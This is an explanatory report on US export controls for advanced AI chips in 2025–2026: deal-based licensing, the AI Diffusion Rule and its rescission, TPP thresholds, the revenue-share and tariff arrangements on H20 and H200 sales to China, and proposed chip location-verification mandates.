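# Deal-based AI chip export policy in the second Trump administration and the prospects for mandatory chip security features

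## What are deal-based export policy and hardware mandates?

An export control is a law that requires a company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep the best ones out of China. Two American companies, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the chips in dispute.

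Under deal-based, or transactional, export policy, a government decides who may buy these chips by bargaining with a particular company or foreign government. The US government has often done this in Donald Trump's second term, which began in January 2025, and has taken payments, investment or trade concessions in return. Over the same period, members of Congress and researchers have pressed for hardware mandates, which are legal duties to build or activate a security function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) or its supporting software before export. Most proposals seek a way to check where a chip is after it has left the country. In principle, a government could combine the two by making a security function one of the terms of a deal.

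### How the government controls a chip export

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the Act gives the President broad authority over "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, and has no expiry date, unlike earlier export control statutes. Under the Act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code, the government may use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy makes them necessary. The system must also be "transparent, predictable, and timely", which critics of deal-making can cite, and flexible enough to meet new threats, which its defenders can cite.

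The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, turns the Act into regulations. It lists items by technical characteristics and sorts countries into groups. Exporters check whether their product needs a licence for its destination and, if so, apply for one. An application for AI chips must state the total computing power of the shipment and include a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. Officials from other departments, above all Defense, help evaluate applications.

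Much then depends on which licensing policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an application unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge it on stated criteria, with no presumption either way. The policy also affects how many companies apply, because exporters are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

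The January rule also gives an idea of what "stated criteria" can be. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
- the recipient screens its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network;
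- an independent American laboratory will test a sample before export.

An application without these certifications falls back under the presumption of denial. The certifications entitle the exporter only to a review, and BIS and the other agencies can still deny the application.

The chip export controls on China date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the chip thresholds and extended the licence requirement to many more countries. The 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres are. That provision has remained in force, and BIS reminded exporters of it in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

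The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write such rules quickly because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. So it often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, while the public is still commenting. When companies complained about the speed of the 2022 controls, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

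### Total processing performance

To say which chips count as advanced, BIS needs a number. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), and the 2023 rule contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. The exporter adds up the result for every processing unit on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Manufacturers also advertise faster "sparse" figures, which depend on skipping zeros, but only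 the dense figure counts for a chip that handles both sparse and dense data.

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the China sales, does about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so it already includes the factor of 2. Multiplying it by the bit length gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with short numbers and chips that work with long ones on the same scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. That figure is also the most important threshold in the 2023 rule, which puts data-centre chips at 4,800 or above in the most tightly controlled class. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall in that class if its performance per unit of silicon area is high enough. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold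 but below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, which also has a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

The same unit can measure the computing power of a whole data centre. Under an interim final rule of 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 758 H200s provide 12 million TPP, which is not many chips for a modern data centre.

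### What makes an export policy deal-based

An arrangement is a deal if the government sets the terms with one particular party and gets something in return, and the executive branch can change the terms at will. A published rule, by contrast, binds everyone alike. For example, anyone who makes a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 can read in the 2023 rule that the chip needs a licence for China, and know that the same requirement applies to every competitor.

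Ordinary licensing also involves plenty of discretion, which makes its contrast with deals less clear. Each licence goes to one applicant, and officials may attach conditions that they would not ask of another. Negotiating with a single company is therefore not enough to make an arrangement a deal. A better indicator is what the government gets in return. Requiring the buyer to screen its customers addresses a risk that the export itself creates, while a share of the revenue or a promise to build factories in the United States does not.

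The executive's ability to change the terms is also a matter of degree. BIS can rewrite its regulations without notice, but it normally has to publish the new text, which then applies to everyone. Even these limits have not always held. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and would replace it later, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule eighteen months later. Until then, according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

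The H200 sales are a good case for applying the tests. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China, according to a timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government got something in return, since 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. The terms are also easy to change. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the January 2026 rule that followed as "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint", because the administration can alter it at any time and approve exports above the threshold.

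The remaining test, whether the terms were set with one party, is harder to apply. The January rule is formally general, since any American exporter with a chip under the ceilings can use it. But the government collects the payment through a separate 25% import tariff, and CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) found that only two chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X, fall under both the rule and the tariff. The policy is therefore probably best described as a deal, even though it was issued as a rule.

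### What a chip could have to do

Proposed chip security features range from mild to drastic. Location verification is any method of confirming that an exported chip is at the location stated in its licence or reported by its buyer. Tamper resistance makes it hard to open or alter the chip or its firmware without breaking it or leaving a trace. Workload verification would let an outsider check what kind of computation a chip has done, such as whether it was used to help train a very large model. Remote disabling would let the manufacturer or a government slow down or switch off a chip after its sale.

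Location verification burdens buyers the least, because the chip keeps working as before. It is meant to catch diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a user or country not authorised to have it. It does little about remote access, because a barred company can rent computing power over a network while the chips stay in the building named in the licence. CNAS said of the January rule that location checks could help flag diversion to military-linked facilities but would not stop military-linked users from reaching the chips through the cloud.

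The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress, would require a "chip security mechanism", which is a broader term than "hardware mandate". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore carry out the Act by sending people to count chips, without asking Nvidia to change its chips. Press reports often call the bill a chip-tracking mandate, but the department would decide whether it became one.

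### Four legal routes to a requirement

A statute, a regulation or a licence condition could require a security function on exported chips, or the manufacturer could choose to add one. The most important differences between these routes are whom they bind and who can undo them.

A statute binds the executive as well as the companies, and only another statute can repeal it. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a mechanism on covered chips that are exported. But the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, which leaves the department considerable discretion. Legislation can also be slow. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and in early December 2026 it was still awaiting inclusion in the National Defense Authorization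 Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches other legislation.

BIS could also write a requirement into its regulations without Congress. The U.S. Code lets the Commerce Secretary license exports and take "any other action" that is necessary to carry out the 2018 Act and not prohibited by another law. CNAS has suggested that BIS use its powers to require location verification. Such a regulation would apply to every exporter of the chips it covered, but BIS could stop enforcing it by press release, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

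A licence condition is narrower because it would bind only one exporter, for particular shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would approve a sale on the condition that the chips have a particular function. This route fits most easily with deal-making, because the government is already negotiating with the company. Outsiders might never learn of the condition, though. BIS told a commenter who had asked for more data that the law requires it to keep certain licensing information confidential unless it finds that release is in the national interest.

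Voluntary adoption is not a mandate, because no law requires it, but it can still put working technology on the market. A company can add a feature faster than any agency can require it, though it can also drop the feature just as quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) reports that the company announced wider export control and national security programmes on 30 November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress that week.

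### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it.
- May 2025: Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act.
- May 2025: During Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announce plans for a large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.
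- August 2025: Trump confirms that Nvidia and AMD will pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips for China to case-by-case review.
- March 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee passes its version of the Chip Security Act.
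- 19 November 2026: BIS's interim final rule on remote access takes effect and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee, and its chair, Tim Scott, signals support for adding the chip bills to the NDAA, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

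## What did the AI Diffusion Rule require, and what was lost when it was dropped?

The AI Diffusion Rule put exports of advanced AI chips to all countries under one published set of terms. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and other countries that worried American officials. According to the rule's official text, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), this left a gap because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. BIS therefore required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for the buyers it considered safest.

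### The country tiers

Commentators usually describe three tiers of countries, although the rule did not number them. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they first certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most powerful models.

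The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for them.

The middle tier contained all the other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule applied to where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was located, so an Indian company with a data centre in Germany could not use the German exemption.

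### The national cap and the ways past it

For the middle tier, BIS would presume approval of licences until a country had received 790 million TPP, and would refuse applications after that. Dividing the cap by the H200's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

That was the total for all three years from 2025 to 2027. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Because BIS set the cap in computing power, a country that bought chips twice as powerful as the H200 could have had only half as many.

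A cap of 49,900 chips is tight for a country with ambitions in AI, but it applied only to ordinary licences. Small orders were exempt, and large data-centre operators could apply to become "validated end users", which BIS would vet once and then allow to receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit | In H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
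| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | about 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, after the government gives security assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | about 99,800 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to about 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one country | depends on the company |

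National status was for companies that wanted to build in one particular country. Each company's quota did not count towards the national cap, and several companies could have quotas in the same country. BIS set these quotas to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

Universal status was for companies based in the top tier, in practice mainly the big American cloud firms. One approval would let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, as long as it placed no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half at home. An American cloud firm that owned the equivalent of a million H200s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, which is more than Poland's whole national cap.

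### The control on model weights

The rule also covered AI models for the first time. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and it would presume denial outside the top tier. BIS said it was stricter with weights than with chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and a single leak can't be undone.

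The rule's controls on model weights had large exceptions. BIS exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, as well as any model less capable than the best published one. The second exception raised the threshold for control as published models improved, since guarding a model is pointless when anyone can download a better one. Companies based in top-tier countries could store their weights in most of the world if the facility met the security conditions. The rule added no new restrictions on using models over the internet, such as through a chatbot.

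BIS also claimed jurisdiction over the weights of any model above the threshold that a foreign company trained abroad on chips subject to American export law.

### Security conditions on data centres

A company that wanted validated status had to accept a long list of duties, which the rule sets out in an annex called Supplement No. 10. The full wording is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policies. Some of the duties are very concrete:

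- The data centre had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year.
- The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies.
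- Twice a year it had to give BIS an account, facility by facility, of the chips it had bought, moved, installed and lost.
- It had to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

The operator also had to vet its staff, plan secure chip shipments with the chipmaker, and let BIS audit its records and buildings. BIS could revoke the status of an operator that failed to comply.

### Did the rule require anything of the chip itself?

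The AI Diffusion Rule did not require Nvidia or AMD to build or activate a security function before export, though two of its conditions came close to doing so.

Validated operators had to install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". The duty fell on the data centre operator, who could probably have met it with sealed server racks and monitoring software. The operator could also have bought chips with built-in tamper protection, but the rule did not require this.

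The other condition required companies applying for national status to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the authorised country, for example "from the ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping is a short message that a computer answers at once. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the machine that sent it can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Most later proposals for location verification use the same basic idea, which BIS had put into a regulation four months before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act.

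The requirement was still weak. The applicant only had to give an overview of its ability, using any method it chose. A ping also proves only that some machine nearby answered. To prove that a particular chip answered, the chip must sign the reply with a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. BIS would have had to ask separately for this function, which has to be built into the chip or its firmware.

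The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could easily have added conditions for national applicants, because the rule allowed "other requirements" depending on the risks of the location. For universal applicants, it could demand nothing beyond Supplement No. 10 when it granted the original status. However, it kept the right to add conditions when such a company moved chips into a new country, and it could have amended the supplement itself by issuing another interim final rule. BIS openly cited this kind of control as an advantage, arguing that a worldwide licence requirement would let it impose conditions even where the risk of diversion was low.

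### Objections and replies

The rule was unpopular with nearly everyone who sold chips or wanted to buy them. On the day of its release, Nvidia complained that officials had drafted it in secret and without proper review by Congress, and that the United States would lose its lead by restricting technology already in wide use. Microsoft could have expected universal status, but its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the middle tier would still do harm. He thought customers in countries such as Poland, India and Israel would doubt that they could get enough American chips in future and would turn to China.

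Governments disliked the ranking as much as the caps. BIS meant the top tier to contain countries with good safeguards against diversion and companies likely to serve allied interests. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market, with ten members in the top tier and the others outside it, and said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. The single-market objection seems to be the strongest of the complaints, because chips can move freely between Germany and Poland, which makes a cap on Poland hard to enforce and likely to cause resentment.

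Much of the rule's explanation seems written to answer critics. BIS pointed out that small buyers needed no licence, that trustworthy large buyers could get far more than the national cap, and that a published three-year schedule of quotas would make planning easier. It expected companies to make only about 800 additional filings, which is modest for a worldwide scheme, but that figure leaves out the cost of rebuilding data centres to the required standard.

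The AI developer Anthropic defended the rule in April 2025 and wanted parts of it to be stricter. It asked BIS to lower the limit on orders that needed no licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase among many small buyers. It also wanted middle-tier countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments.

The prediction that buyers would turn to China depends on whether China had chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration's head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected the Chinese company Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. If he was right, countries in the middle tier could have bought few Chinese chips in 2025. But the caps were meant to run until the end of 2027, and the critics' prediction becomes more plausible as Chinese production grows.

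### Eighteen months without a replacement

At first, it seemed the rule might survive the change of president. In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised the law firm's clients to start preparing, arguing that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, or with the main security conditions on data centres until January 2026.

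BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before the May deadline. It said it would publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would burden American companies and had insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier, which are similar to the objections above.

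On the same day, BIS issued three pieces of guidance. In the first, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law. In the second, it warned that a company might need a licence if it knew that its chips would train AI models for certain Chinese users. In the third, it listed warning signs of diversion, such as a new customer with no history of buying such chips, and suggested checks for exporters. BIS was asking companies to look harder at their customers, but it added no conditions on the chips or the data centres that housed them.

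A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule remained in force while BIS ignored most of it. The rule had replaced several older, narrower licence requirements with a single worldwide one, and if BIS was no longer enforcing that one, it was unclear whether the older requirements still applied. The most important of these was the 2023 requirement covering Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

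BIS settled this point a year later, in its May 2026 guidance. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), the 2023 requirement was in the same paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had written to cover all destinations. BIS was therefore enforcing that paragraph for Chinese customers but not for, say, Polish ones, which an exporter could not have learned from reading the regulations. Morrison Foerster wrote in November 2026 that companies still had no clear answer about other parts of the rule that merely restated earlier BIS guidance.

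The decision not to enforce the rule was also legally doubtful. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the press release was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before they take effect. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that nobody had validly excused companies from complying with it. In practice, companies ran little risk as long as BIS kept its promise not to enforce the rule, but BIS could have withdrawn that promise.

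The administration occasionally appeared to be working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 listed a plan to rescind portions of the rule and create a "more streamlined framework". In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a draft that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because of smuggling. On 26 February 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations announced that it had received a final rule from BIS (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). This rule belonged to the same rulemaking as the Diffusion Rule but was now titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". Given that title, it may address location verification for advanced chips, which the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends exploring.

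BIS had still not formally rescinded the old rule by the middle of 2026 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). It did so on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule mainly about remote access. That rule had a different rulemaking number from the February draft, so the draft was probably not just an early version of it. The November rule removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exemptions, and it restored the older licence requirements for particular groups of countries. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule: an exemption for companies that manufacture or store chips abroad, and the worldwide reach of American jurisdiction over advanced chips made with American technology.

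### What was lost

When the rule was dropped, the United States lost a convenient place to add a hardware mandate, though the rule never contained one. Supplement No. 10 was a single list of conditions for data-centre operators all over the world. If BIS had added a requirement to use chips that can prove their location, every validated operator would have had to comply or risk its status. The requirement would have applied to buyers rather than Nvidia, but it could have had much the same effect on Nvidia as a direct mandate. When most of a company's largest customers need a feature, it is usually cheaper to put it in every chip than to make two versions.

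The rule's technical conditions would have reached buyers in most countries, because about 120 countries were in the middle tier. How much computing power they would have covered is much less certain. Companies in the top tier could buy chips for their home markets with only a certificate, and small orders needed even less. Coverage would also have depended heavily on how many large cloud firms decided that universal status was worth its conditions. BIS could have closed some of these gaps by adding a technical condition to the certificates too, though that would have given US allies another reason to complain.

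The framework was also untested, because its security conditions never came into force. Nobody knows whether BIS had the staff to check chip inventories on several continents. The framework wasn't guaranteed to last either, since BIS could drop the list as quickly as it could add to it.

The rule left room for bargaining. A middle-tier government could double its national cap by giving Washington security assurances, and national validated status may have depended on an agreement between governments (one passage makes this a condition, while another says only that officials may seek one). But BIS had published the reward in advance and offered it to every country in the tier, and it asked for better protection for the chips in return, without any payment or promise of investment. BIS had also promised to publish running totals of how much of its cap each country had used, which would have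 let outsiders see who was getting chips and how many.

Since May 2025, BIS has had no similarly broad list to amend. An official who wants a location check on chips bound for a given country has had to raise it in the negotiations for that sale and weigh it against everything else the government wants from the buyer.

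## How did the payments for H20 and H200 sales to China work, and were they lawful?

The US government has twice asked for a share of the revenue from AI chip sales to China. In August 2025 it asked for 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earned from chips they had designed for the Chinese market, and in December 2025 it asked for 25% on the much more powerful H200. The 15% share was only an understanding between the White House and the two companies, and it was probably unlawful. The 25% became an import tariff, which is easier to defend, although a court could still decide that it is really a tax on exports. Neither payment seems to have raised much money, mostly because the Chinese government stopped its companies from buying many of the chips.

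### The H20 and the 15% arrangement

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds in BIS's 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, about half of the 4,800 threshold and less than a sixth of the H200's. But its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule.

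Nvidia now had H20s in stock and commitments to buy more, but far fewer customers for them. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports a resulting charge of $4.5 billion. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

The government reversed itself in mid-July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. Officials began reviewing applications later that month, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The payment terms followed on 11 August, when Trump confirmed that the two companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales and said he had first asked Jensen Huang for 20%. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was soon presenting the arrangement as a model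 for other companies selling sensitive technology.

But the arrangement had no published text. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors on 27 August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% and that the government "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement". The government does not seem to have published one since. According to Fortune, Nvidia warned in a securities filing that a request for a percentage of its revenue could expose it to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay.

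Nvidia paid very little, if anything. It sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to 27 July 2025, according to the results it filed in August (Nvidia, 2025). The government granted the licences that month, and sales under them brought in about $60 million in total, according to Nvidia's annual report. Fifteen per cent of that is $9 million, and the report's account of the H20 does not mention a payment. Chinese officials had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chip, partly by alleging that it might contain a backdoor.

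AMD did more business. It told investors in February 2026 that it had sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025. A 15% payment on those sales would be about $59 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was prepared to pay, but it is unclear whether it did.

### What the January rule requires for an H200 sale

On 8 December 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved customers. He said the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel, but he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. The administration put the policy into two legal documents that took effect on 15 January 2026. A BIS rule made the sales possible, and a presidential proclamation created the 25% charge.

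A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between a chip and its memory, often limits how fast the chip can run a large model. These limits allow the H200 and AMD's best chip of the same period but exclude Blackwell.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings | Subject to the 25% tariff |
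|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | yes | no |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes | yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | no | no |

The volume limit is more complicated than "half of American sales" suggests. In the regulation's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security measures it in computing power. The total TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same model shipped to American customers for use at home, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, about 85% of them to American customers:

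2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X brings the limit to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s. The limit will probably not rise much, because American buyers switched to newer chips in early 2025. A chip that a company sells only in China would have a quota of zero, so Nvidia could not use the rule to sell another model like the H20.

The condition about American supply is very demanding as written. The exporter must show, with data, that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, including its newest. It must also certify that the Chinese order will not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. CNAS thought nobody could credibly promise this. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of both the H200 and Blackwell, had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, and the main suppliers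 of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026.

Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it faced supply constraints as it shipped Blackwell and Rubin systems. But it also reported a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and purchase commitments, so some of the chips for China may have needed no new capacity.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, weapons programmes or companies on the American blacklist. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and physically protects the chips, and list any intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out computing power may share the weights of models trained on the chips only with parties disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees otherwise. Nearly all of this information comes from the buyer.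 BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by whatever methods it finds appropriate.

The last condition is a test by a laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. The laboratory chooses a sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connections to other chips are no better than the exporter declared. This would catch an exporter who shipped a better chip under an H200 label, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterwards.

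### Why a chip made in Taiwan passes through the United States

The January rule makes it almost impossible to ship H200s directly to China from Taiwan, where they are made. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so an application to ship one from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. The laboratory test must also take place in the United States. Nvidia reported that its licence requires an inspection there before any shipment to the customer, and that "as a result" each H200 is subject to a 25% tariff when it enters the United States.

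The tariff rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. Trump's proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on a Commerce Department finding that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The 25% duty applies to a very small group of chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives the two bands:

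- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which fits the H200;
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, which fits the MI325X.

The proclamation then exempts such chips from the duty if they are imported for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, or consumer and civil industrial products. The Commerce Secretary can add other exemptions. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

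An importer who re-exports goods can ordinarily reclaim nearly all of the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff. Companies can also sometimes avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign-trade zone, a supervised site that customs law treats as outside the country's customs territory. The BIS rule prevents this by requiring the laboratory to do its testing inside the customs territory.

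### The two payments on a $1 billion shipment

The 15% arrangement applied to revenue, so the sum is easy. On a $1 billion sale the company would owe $150 million.

A tariff applies to customs value, which is normally the price in the sale that brings the goods into the United States. An H200's customs value could be quite different from what the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia buys finished chips from its manufacturers, imports them and resells them to China, the customs value may be close to the manufacturing price. US customs law also generally excludes design work done in the United States from customs value, and that work accounts for a large part of what an Nvidia chip is worth.

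The value that Nvidia declares is not public, but the payment depends heavily on it:

| Customs value of chips that sell for $1 billion | Duty at 25% | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $250 million | 25% |
| $600 million | $150 million | 15% |
| $250 million | $62.5 million | 6.25% |

The bottom row uses Nvidia's company-wide cost of revenue, which was 25% of sales in the quarter to July 2026. This is a rough guide because margins on an older chip sold to China may be lower. If the customs value is less than 60% of the selling price, the government gets less from the 25% tariff than it would from 15% of revenue. Trump's announcement that the United States would receive 25% is accurate only if the customs value is the full selling price.

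Nvidia bears the cost of the tariff. It said in its August 2026 report that it had been unable to pass any of that cost on to customers and did not expect to.

### The ban on licence fees

The 15% arrangement has an obvious legal problem, because section 1756 of the Export Control Reform Act states that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application.

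The government could argue that a share of revenue is not a fee of this kind, since a company owes nothing for applying and pays only if it sells. That reading is narrow but not absurd. Even if a court accepted it, the government would still need authority from Congress to collect the money, and it has not publicly identified a law that provides it. In August 2025, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt told reporters that the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics.

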